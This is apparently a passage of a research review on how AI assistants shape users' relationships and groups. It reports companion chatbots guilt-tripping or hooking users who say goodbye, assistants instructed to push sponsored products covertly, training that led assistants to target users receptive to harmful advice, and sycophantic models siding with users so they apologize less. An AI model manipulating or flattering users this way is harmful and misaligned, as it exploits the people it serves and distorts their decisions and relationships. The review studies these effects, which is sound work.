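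In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six tactics. The chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, claimed that their leaving hurt it, pressed them with questions, ignored the goodbye, or role-played holding them back by force. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is run by a public benefit corporation to support people's wellbeing and used none of these tactics, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to use them.

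De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When Jessie replied with an ordinary farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average. When she replied that she wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6, about 16 times as many (the paper's abstract gives the largest increase in engagement as 14 times). They also stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16.

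The other tactics also worked, but less well. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" hook, and anger led people to send more messages after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters were still telling Jessie that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

An extra minute or so is not much, and in a further experiment the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that tracked both effects would probably drop the clinging messages and keep the hook, since only 4% of those who kept writing after the hook reacted badly to it.

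De Freitas and colleagues did not audit general assistants such as ChatGPT. But an assistant that reads Ana's messages has better ways to keep her talking than a companion that invents a secret. "Before you go, have you seen what Ben wrote?" would be hard to ignore, and also hard to object to, because it would sometimes be a useful reminder.

### Influence that somebody ordered

An audit of farewells can't show whether a company asked for a tactic or the model picked it up in training. When a seller does ask for influence, the effect can be large. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalog. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways:

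| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

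Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade. The warning and labels did not reduce its influence by a statistically significant amount. People seemed fairly happy with their choices. They were about as likely as the others to keep the book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead, and most of those who kept it still wanted it after learning about the promotion.

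The chatbots personalized their praise of sponsored books and mentioned how popular the books were. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the alternatives or described them in a flat sentence or two. Without saying anything false, an assistant could steer Ana toward buying Ben a present instead of calling him, by mentioning the call only briefly and without enthusiasm. Still, the books were cheap and people had no strong feelings about them, so it should be harder to talk Ana into giving up a friend.

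### Influence that nobody ordered

Training can also produce manipulation that no one requested. Williams and colleagues' assistants, for example, learned to single out the simulated users whose approval they could win with harmful advice. The effect on Ana might be the same either way, but if Meta told Muse to promote a hotel chain, there would be an instruction or contract that a court could demand to see. A habit from training leaves no such record, so investigators have to find it by testing how the model behaves.

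The conversations in which Gemini had only a goal fall in between, because the researchers chose the goal but Gemini used manipulation without being told to. This may well be the most common case in practice. A company could tell its assistant to encourage bookings without saying how. If the assistant then used peer pressure, the company could truthfully say it never asked for that.

### Does personal information help?

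Early results suggested that a chatbot is more persuasive when it has information about the person it is talking to. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to a person's psychological profile were more influential than generic ones. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran short debates with 900 people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about the person.

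That figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it can't show how much the personal facts contributed. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The researchers originally reported a significant difference here too, but they had made a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report the corrected estimate that the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%. The margin of error runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the facts may have helped a great deal or not at all.

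A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found almost no benefit from using personal information. It had 19 models discuss politics with 76,977 British adults. In some conversations the models could use the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some versions also used nine facts about the person, such as age and party. This information made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no way of using it added more than one point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

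A later study supports the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots beat champion debaters. But when the chatbots had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, they only tied with debaters who had received coaching. In the earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. An assistant that people use every day could repeat its case whenever the effect wore off.

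Personal information can help an assistant persuade people only if they respond to different appeals. Suppose an assistant has four possible appeals, and each person responds to one of them half the time and to each of the others a tenth of the time. An assistant that picks at random succeeds 20% of the time, while one that knows which appeal suits each person succeeds 50% of the time. But if the same appeal works half the time on everyone, the assistant can reach 50% without knowing anything about the user. Political arguments seem closer to this second case, since a striking fact about taxes can work on almost anyone, whereas "Chloe would love it" works only on someone who cares about Chloe.

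Getting personal details wrong can make an appeal less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found in donation experiments that personalized appeals beat generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong person did consistently worse. An assistant that confuses Ben's troubles with Dev's might therefore be less persuasive than one that knows nothing about either.

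### Memory and trust over time

Most of these experiments lasted one conversation, but an assistant might have to get to know Ana before it gained much influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person.

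Over the course of the study, people felt closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice, whichever of the three versions they used. Those whose chatbot had a memory felt no closer to it than the others did, and they accepted no more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. But the rate at which they revealed personal details grew faster, even though they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If this result holds up, memory leads people to feed more personal information into the feedback loop, perhaps without noticing.

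The chatbots in this study were not trying to steer anyone, so the study can't show how memory would affect a chatbot that was. They also knew only what people had told them or written in the questionnaire. The researchers say other sources, such as email archives and calendars, might have different effects.

A helpful record may not add much influence either. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders with such a record were no more successful than they had been at the first meeting, though chatbots with a helpful record did better than those with a mixed one. People seem to trust a chatbot a good deal at the start, but it can lose that trust.

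### The missing experiment

The null results mostly concern political questions, which have little to do with Ana's friends. If she is deciding whether to go to a party or lend someone money, the decision is largely about her friends. So the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for age and political party doesn't rule out a large effect for knowing about Chloe, though it doesn't make one likely either. Ana already knows Chloe far better than the assistant does, and she may be put off if it mentions Chloe too often.

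The persuaders in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) received information about social connections, but they and their targets were all AI agents in a simulated network. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) offers a useful design for a test on people. Human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 played the same game, with the other person's state of mind either hidden or revealed. A researcher could instead hide or reveal information about the person's friends.

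The participants would be people whose friends had also agreed to take part, because the assistant would read the friends' messages. It would try to steer each participant toward one of two harmless options, such as which of two charities should receive £5, and a coin toss would decide which. There would be three versions of the assistant, with the same model, the same goal and the same limit on the length of replies:

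| Version | What the assistant knows |
|---|---|
| Basic | A short profile of the participant |
| More about the participant | The same profile, plus ten pages about her own habits and opinions |
| About her friends | The same profile, plus ten pages about her friends and what they have been doing |

The important comparison is between the two versions with ten extra pages. If the version that knows her friends does better, their information gives it an advantage that more information about her doesn't. If the two do equally well, the case for keeping friends' messages away from assistants rests more on privacy than on manipulation. Using invented friends as the comparison would be a mistake, because the donation experiments suggest that wrong details put people off, which would make knowing her real friends look more useful than it is.

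A separate experiment should test whether the assistant has more influence just after a quarrel. Participants could keep a daily diary, and when one reported a quarrel, the software would randomly schedule the assistant to approach her either that evening or a week later. This way, the researchers wouldn't have to provoke any quarrels. A month later, they would ask each participant whether she was still happy with her choice and whether she had noticed what the assistant was pushing.

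The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Suppose half the participants choose the assistant's option when the assistant knows only about them, and 55% do when it also knows about their friends. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,560 participants for each version, or nearly 4,700 in all. If each brought three friends, another 14,000 people would have to agree to let an assistant read their messages, and people like Dev would mostly refuse. Detecting a ten-point difference would require only about 385 participants per version. A company with millions of users could run the experiment far more cheaply by letting its assistant use notes about friends for some users and not others, and it would not have to publish the result.

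## What does an assistant do to friendships, couples and families?

An assistant can affect Ana's friendship with Ben even if nobody has asked it to promote anything. It advises her about him, it may write her messages to him, and it keeps a record of what she said, which he might read. Large experiments have tested how the advice affects the person who gets it. The best experiments on messages used strangers discussing policy, and most of the evidence on the records comes from interviews.

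### Advice about a quarrel

Assistants tend to take the user's side, as one might expect when companies train them partly on users' approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' past or intended actions 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the forum had found the poster at fault, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The forum's readers had also heard only the poster's side, so a one-sided story can't fully explain the models' answers.

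The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a quarrel where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In a third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got flattery with those who got criticism. Making amends means apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior.

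| Quarrel | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with replies in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined, with replies said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept to fairly minor quarrels to avoid distressing anyone, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

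A warm tone made no difference to these effects. Neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted it less than when they were told it came from a person. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects.

Participants still rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. They often described the model as "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing their own view.

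Nobody checked who had been at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people who became less willing to apologize may have been right. The experiments also compared flattery only with criticism, and didn't include a neutral chatbot or a group that got no advice. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people less willing to apologize and how much from criticism making them more willing. If criticism accounts for most of it, the result is partly good news, because an assistant that disagrees with users could lead to apologies that wouldn't otherwise happen.

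These results also concern only one side of a quarrel. Suppose Ben consults an assistant too, and each of them apologizes with a probability of 75% after criticism and 50% after flattery, as in the messages. If their decisions are independent, the chance that neither apologizes is about 6% (0.25 × 0.25) when both are criticized, 13% when one is criticized and the other flattered, and 25% when both are flattered. Real apologies are not independent, since one often prompts another, but two flattering assistants could plausibly damage a friendship more than the effect on either person suggests.

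### Three weeks of agreement

Most people who ask an assistant about their friends will do so more than once. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Each person with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

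People with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers found no sign that people with the flattering chatbot spent less time with others.

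They also found no significant change in how well people felt other humans understood them. But people who used the neutral chatbot felt the humans in their lives understood them better than it did by 0.56 points, and this gap was only 0.13 points for people who used the flattering chatbot. The drop in satisfaction went along with the smaller gap. If the smaller gap caused the drop, Ben and Chloe could listen as well as ever and still disappoint Ana a little more.

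In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that it would take slightly more effort to be understood by a friend, relative or partner. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. This could make Ana less likely to take a quarrel to Chloe, who knows Ben and could tell her something the assistant can't. But the experiment didn't follow participants to see whether they went on to talk to the people close to them.

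Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether flattery turns people against the person they have quarreled with. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but Cheng and colleagues had compared flattery with criticism, and had also found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. So the important difference may be whether the assistant challenges Ana at all. An assistant that politely lists several points of view might leave her about as sure of herself as one that flatters her.

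When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that its advice was objective. Many people therefore choose the flattering style even when they can compare all three and seem to notice the difference.

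The participants used GPT-4o, an old model, with no memory between conversations. An assistant with memory might flatter more effectively, or it might notice that this is Ana's fourth quarrel with Ben about the same thing. Li and colleagues caution that the three-week findings apply only to the styles and population that the researchers tested. They also describe a hypothetical user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted, and an assistant that learns which explanations the user accepts. Each reply looks reasonable, but together the replies make other explanations harder to consider. Still, Li and colleagues don't want assistants to become confrontational whenever a conversation repeats itself.

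### Messages written with help

Ana might also ask her assistant to write to Ben. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied a simple form of this help that was already in wide use. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text, and gave some of them "smart replies", short answers suggested by Google's software. Smart replies made up about 14% of the messages. Using them made people seem more cooperative to their partners, who also felt closer to them. Because the suggestions were assigned at random and the partners couldn't see them, this is good evidence that the suggestions caused the warmer impression.

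The more people thought their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they found that partner, and the less close they felt. The researchers didn't control who became suspicious, so people may have guessed that a cold partner was relying on software. People also guessed poorly, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. Someone like Dev, who writes every word himself, could therefore make a worse impression because a friend wrongly suspects he had help.

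In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, the researchers varied the suggestions. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's did. Google's suggestions made conversations no more positive than having no suggestions. A company can therefore have some influence over the tone of people's conversations by choosing which suggestions to show.

Later research deals more with personal messages. According to *Human 2.0?*, a review of work on AI and well-being, people who believe that AI helped with an emotional message tend to see it as less authentic and less effortful, and to trust the sender less. They seem to mind the sender handing over the effort more than the use of AI itself. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites experiments in which admitting to AI help lowered trust in the sender, and reports that users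 of writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones. Much of this evidence comes from people judging hypothetical messages, and they may be more forgiving of a real apology from an old friend.

Assistants also have benefits. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can help people feel heard, though less so when its words are labeled as AI. Hohenstein and colleagues mention earlier work in which people whose conversation went badly put some of the blame on the AI instead of their partner. So if Ben knows that software wrote Ana's clumsy message, he may hold it against her less.

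Help with writing can also make an apology weaker evidence that the sender is sorry. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the people who have hurt a friend are truly sorry, and that without help 80% of the sorry people and 20% of the others write a thoughtful apology. A friend who receives one can then be 80% sure that it is sincere. If assistants raise both figures to 90%, more of the sorry people write a thoughtful apology, but the chance that one is sincere falls to 50%, which is what the friend would have guessed before reading it. Ben would have to look for other evidence, such as whether Ana comes to see him. The help could therefore be good for individual senders and still make everyone's apologies less convincing, including Dev's.

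### What couples report

Experiments with strangers leave out most of what makes a partner's message matter. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. These are anecdotes, and search phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me" favor hidden and disputed use. The collection can show what people say they do and how they justify it, but not how common the practice is or whether it helps.

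Many users described the assistant as a translator. One was sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive, and another wanted words that "wouldn't make things worse". Wang and Luppi argue that a person can hand over the wording of a feeling but not the feeling itself. Greeting cards and friends have long helped with the wording. An assistant offers the same help to people who never learned to talk about their feelings, and it is available in the middle of an argument, when a bad message can do the most harm.

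An assistant could also calm a dispute, as a human mediator can. Wang and Luppi draw on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that a mediator can reconcile two people by restating their claims without the emotion. But both people know about a mediator. Wang and Luppi call a relationship a "covert triad" when it looks like two people but an assistant also takes part, usually with only one partner's knowledge. They count an assistant as a third party when it interprets the other person and suggests what to say and why, but not when it only fixes spelling.

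People who had received such messages wrote about authenticity or hidden use more often than users did, in 24 of 26 accounts compared with 22 of 62. The search terms probably explain part of this difference, and recipients who never found out, or didn't mind, had little reason to post. Still, both partners could be sincere. Ana may feel that an apology is hers because she means it, while Ben feels cheated because he thought she had found the words herself.

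A sycophantic assistant also makes a poor go-between. If Ana pastes in Ben's message and asks what he meant, the assistant's interpretation will affect her reply, and Ben won't know there is anything to correct. Couples who use an assistant openly could at least each tell it their side. Wang and Luppi found some open and mutual use, although they were mostly looking for problems.

### Accounts that other people can read

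When Ana complains about Ben to an assistant, the app usually saves a transcript, unlike when she complains to Chloe over coffee. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several people can open such records. They surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a paid AI account, most often with family, and interviewed 36 people.

The most common rule was to respect each other's privacy, but people often left it unspoken. Of the 36 interviewees, 30 admitted opening someone else's chats. One married couple turned out to have opposite rules, since one thought it was fine to look and the other thought even spouses should have privacy. Opening a chat often left no trace, and people had to break the rule themselves to check whether others were obeying it.

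People who expected someone else to read their chats left out or deleted sensitive things, and they also adapted in other ways. One used more formal and polite language, and others kept a separate free account for private matters. Some preferred to share with strangers. One interviewee said they would feel "more self-conscious, almost shy" sharing with close friends. An assistant is therefore less useful for thinking about friends or relatives when those people can read the chats.

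After a fight, one man asked the shared assistant whether his girlfriend wasn't the one at fault. She read the question and asked him why he had put it that way. Chen and colleagues cite such cases as examples of private prompts leading to confrontation. Song and colleagues treat this one as an example of people writing with other readers in mind, so he may have half expected her to see it. This is a single story, and we can't tell from it whether the conversation that followed harmed the couple.

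Other interviewees described benefits. One learned from the chats that their brother had gastroenteritis, and was glad to know. Several learned better ways to use the assistant by reading what others had asked.

The study has no comparison group and its participants are not a representative sample, so it can't show how much sharing changes behavior. Its participants also knew that others had the password. Ana has her own account, but a partner who knows her phone's passcode could read much the same material. If her assistant has memory, he might be able to just ask it what she has said about him. Notifying her whenever someone opens her chats on another device might help with shared passwords. Song and colleagues cite research by Birnholtz and others in which people spied less when the other person could tell. But these notifications wouldn't help if her partner read the chats on her phone.

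### Parents and children

Many people think a parent has a better claim to read a user's chats than a friend or partner does. Parents also have reason to worry, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite severe cases in which flattering chatbots made self-harm more likely. But a child may use the assistant to think about the parent who is reading. A mother in the Korean study read what her son had written about his feelings after a scolding, and thought it might have been better not to.

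Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, interviewed 12 families and identified six types, including skeptical, hands-on, trusting and independent families. The types differed partly in how much control the parents kept. According to Chen and colleagues, some parents read their children's chat histories, screened prompts, required permission or supervised use, which left the children with less control over their own conversations. Zhang and colleagues also identified other strategies, including using the assistant together and teaching children about it, according to *What Parents Can See* (2026). The sample is too small to show which approach works best.

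*Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026) found that many of the Saudi parents it studied monitored their children by sharing an account with them. It suggests that these parents either lacked parental controls or didn't know about them. A shared account lets the parent read everything, whereas a well-designed control could report signs of danger and keep the rest private. The child can also read what the parent has asked. Some people in the same study had bought shared subscriptions from strangers to save money, and reported finding medical records, personal photographs and private family messages in the chat histories.

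Parents knowing too little about their children's AI use may be a more common problem than heavy monitoring. *What Parents Can See* cites research in which most parents were unaware of how their children use AI. In another study it cites, only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. Talking with a child reveals less than reading their chat history, but it lets the child choose what to share.

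Monitoring a child can also expose the child's friends. For example, a girl might ask the assistant how to help a classmate who has stopped eating, and her mother might read the chat. The mother may be able to help, but the classmate had chosen to tell only the girl.

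## Can an assistant change how a whole group of people behaves?

An assistant's influence on a user can pass to her contacts, even if no assistant ever addresses them. If Ana's assistant talks her out of apologizing to Ben, the two might stop coming to the same dinners, and their friend Dev would then see less of both. An assistant can also change a group by giving many of its members similar advice. Experiments on social networks provide fairly good evidence that influence passes between friends, though none tested a present-day assistant. The evidence on similar advice is newer and more limited.

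### How a small effect adds up

Even small spillovers from users to their contacts can add up. Suppose an assistant raises each user's chance of joining a protest by 2 percentage points, and each user has 10 contacts whose chances rise by 0.2 points. Among 1,000 users and their 10,000 contacts, 20 more users and 20 more contacts would join, so half the effect would be among people the assistant never addressed.

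This calculation assumes that none of the contacts use the assistant, and that the effects of several users on one contact add up, so Dev, who has three friends with assistants, would shift by 0.6 points. The calculation also assumes that everyone shifts in the same direction, which isn't always true. For example, if Ana's assistant gets her the last table at a restaurant, Ben is less likely to eat there.

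The calculation also assumes that influence stops after one step. If each contact passed on a tenth of their own shift to 10 more people, every further step would add another 2 points and the total would grow without limit. Real growth would be limited because friends' circles overlap and each person can join a given protest only once. But the total still depends heavily on how much people pass on. If they passed on a twentieth instead of a tenth, each step would add half as much as the one before, and the total would never exceed 4 points.

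Many contacts will have assistants of their own. If a share p of everybody's contacts use the assistant, and influence stops after one step, a non-user shifts by 2p points and a user by 2 + 2p:

| Share of people who use the assistant | Shift for a user | Shift for a non-user | Non-users' share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 0.2 points | 45% |
| 50% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point | 25% |
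| 90% | 3.8 points | 1.8 points | 5% |

As more people adopt the assistant, non-users account for less of the total effect, but each one's behavior changes more. When 90% of people use it, Dev, who doesn't, changes his behavior almost as much as he would if he used it and his friends didn't.

In this example, users and non-users always differ by 2 points, so a company that gave the assistant to a random half of people and compared the halves would find a 2-point effect. If everyone adopted it, everyone would shift by 4 points. An ordinary A/B test would miss half the effect because the people without the assistant are influenced by friends who use it. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to assign entire circles of friends to have the assistant or not.

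### Voting messages on Facebook

The best evidence of spillover comes from an experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). On election day, about 60 million adult Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

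People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. Without the faces, the message made no difference. This supports the suspicion that suggestions have more influence when they come with friends' names, although a picture in a feed is very different from a conversation.

The researchers also estimated how much a user's chance of voting rose for each close friend who received the message. They defined close friends as the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook, which gave the average user about 10. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the presidential election of 2012, with a stricter definition of close friends:

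| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the message | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Effect of each close friend who received it | 0.22 points | 0.10 points |
| Close friends per user | about 10 | about 5 |
| Extra votes from the direct effect | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes through friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

In both elections, most of the extra votes came through friends. But about 98% of users in each experiment were assigned to receive the message, so Facebook had also messaged most of these friends. The experiments show that influence passes between close friends, but reveal little about someone like Dev, who gets no message himself.

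The estimates are also imprecise. In 2010, the researchers found that a close friend had an effect of 0.22 points, but in their simulations chance alone could produce an effect as large as 0.17. In 2012, Jones and colleagues could distinguish the direct effect from zero only after accounting for whether people had voted before.

A study of rain and Facebook posts comes closer to Dev's situation. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and of posts by their friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. This is fairly good evidence that moods spread, even though it wasn't an experiment, because friends in one city can't cause rain in another.

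### Moods and consent

Facebook has also changed which of their friends' posts people saw. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 users over one week in January 2012. For some users, the software hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it hid a share of those that contained negative words. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

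When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These effects are tiny, and the words people wrote may not match how they felt.

Facebook did not ask these users for permission. The researchers argued that people had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its rules for research on people didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, later accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on such research, but was concerned that Facebook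 may not have fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

The friends whose posts disappeared didn't agree to the experiment either. Facebook left their private messages alone, and anyone could still find the hidden posts on a friend's page. An assistant that summarizes a group chat makes similar choices about what Ana sees from her friends, but in private messages. If it regularly left out Chloe's jokes and kept Ben's complaints, Ana might get a gloomier impression of the group. She could check by reading the whole chat, but she uses the summary to avoid doing that.

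### Bots that helped people coordinate

Software can also help people who never deal with it directly. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), 4,000 people played a game in networks of 20. Each player picked one of three colors and could see only their neighbors' colors. The group had five minutes to reach a point where no two neighbors had the same color, and everyone earned more the sooner that happened.

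Groups often got stuck when each player had made the best choice available but a conflict remained somewhere in the network. Someone then had to make a choice that looked worse so that others would change their choices too. In some groups, simple bots took the place of three players. The bots usually chose the color that avoided the most conflicts, but some picked a color at random 10% or 30% of the time.

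Bots that acted randomly 10% of the time and had the most neighbors cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103. They also helped resolve conflicts between people who had no connection to a bot. The other eight combinations of randomness and position made no significant difference, though well-connected bots that never acted randomly made the people around them more likely to get stuck. In a further experiment, the helpful bots worked just as well when players knew about them.

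This is clear evidence of a group-wide effect, but the players all wanted the same thing and couldn't talk. Friends planning a holiday may disagree about what a good outcome would be. Simple bots also increased cooperation in later work by the same two researchers, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Network engineering using autonomous agents increases cooperation in human groups* (2020).

### When everyone asks the same adviser

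Similar advice can change the behavior of people who have never met, whereas friends have to be in touch to influence each other. Li and colleagues argue that even modest effects may matter across large populations, and that repeatedly relying on similar recommendations could reinforce the same bias in many decisions. They present this as a reason for research and haven't measured it.

One cost is that second opinions become worth less. Suppose Ana wants to know whether to lend a cousin money, and she, Ben and Chloe each consult a different adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

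0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. If all three ask the same model and get the same answer, they are right only 80% of the time. They will probably feel more confident than they should, because three people seem to have reached the same view separately.

A model that is wrong as often as independent advisers gives equally good advice on average, but its mistakes are distributed differently. If 100 people consult independent advisers who are wrong a tenth of the time, about 10 people will get bad advice. If they all get the same answer from one model, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does. Real models vary their answers, so they fall somewhere in between.

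Similar advice can make people more alike or less alike. If a model tends to recommend the same restaurants, its users will end up in the same places. But if its answers favor whoever is asking, they can push people like Ana and Ben further apart.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested how groups behave when some members are AI agents running on the same model. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing one abstract shape. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed each player their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Groups in this game gradually settle on a common description.

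With three AI agents in the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups, and the agents mostly seemed to adapt to the people. With eight agents, the descriptions were 23% less alike, and with 12 they were 15% less alike, because neither side fully adapted to the other. With 18 agents, similarity was slightly above the all-human level again, but this time the people had adapted to the agents.

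The descriptions also changed, from words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in groups with three agents to words such as "triangle" and "square" in groups with 18. People in the groups dominated by agents agreed less with the final description, even though they had helped spread it. In groups with fewer agents, people were less willing to copy a partner they thought was an AI.

The agents seem to have had this influence because they started out alike and changed little from round to round. When Chen, Liu and colleagues used a weaker model that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent, groups with eight agents agreed about as well as all-human groups. This suggests more capable assistants could have more influence on how a group talks, even if nobody designs them to persuade.

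The experiment used strangers, a meaningless shape and one family of models, and the agents took part as players instead of advising people. Friends may also hold on to habits and jokes they have shared for years. But if assistants drafted a third of the messages in a group chat, everyone in it, even someone like Dev who writes his own messages, might start to sound like the assistants.

### Assistants that join the conversation

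A group has a better chance of noticing and resisting an assistant's influence when the assistant is shared and everyone can see it. *Group conversational agents* (Yeo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 studies of agents that take part in group conversations. Most of the agents had a narrow role and took part only briefly, so these studies can't show how an assistant would change a group of friends over several years.

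The review also found recurring trade-offs, such as between an agent taking the initiative and a group running itself. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes earlier research on Koala, an agent for brainstorming in the workplace chat app Slack. People preferred working with it, but its unprompted contributions overwhelmed them. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent for group discussions that is designed to avoid this problem. It speaks only when the group misses or misstates a fact, and it first gives people a chance to correct the mistake themselves.

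Some of the best evidence that such agents help comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Everyone knew some of the same facts about the candidates, but each person also had facts the others lacked, and each person's information favored a different candidate. Groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew, which people are often bad at because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

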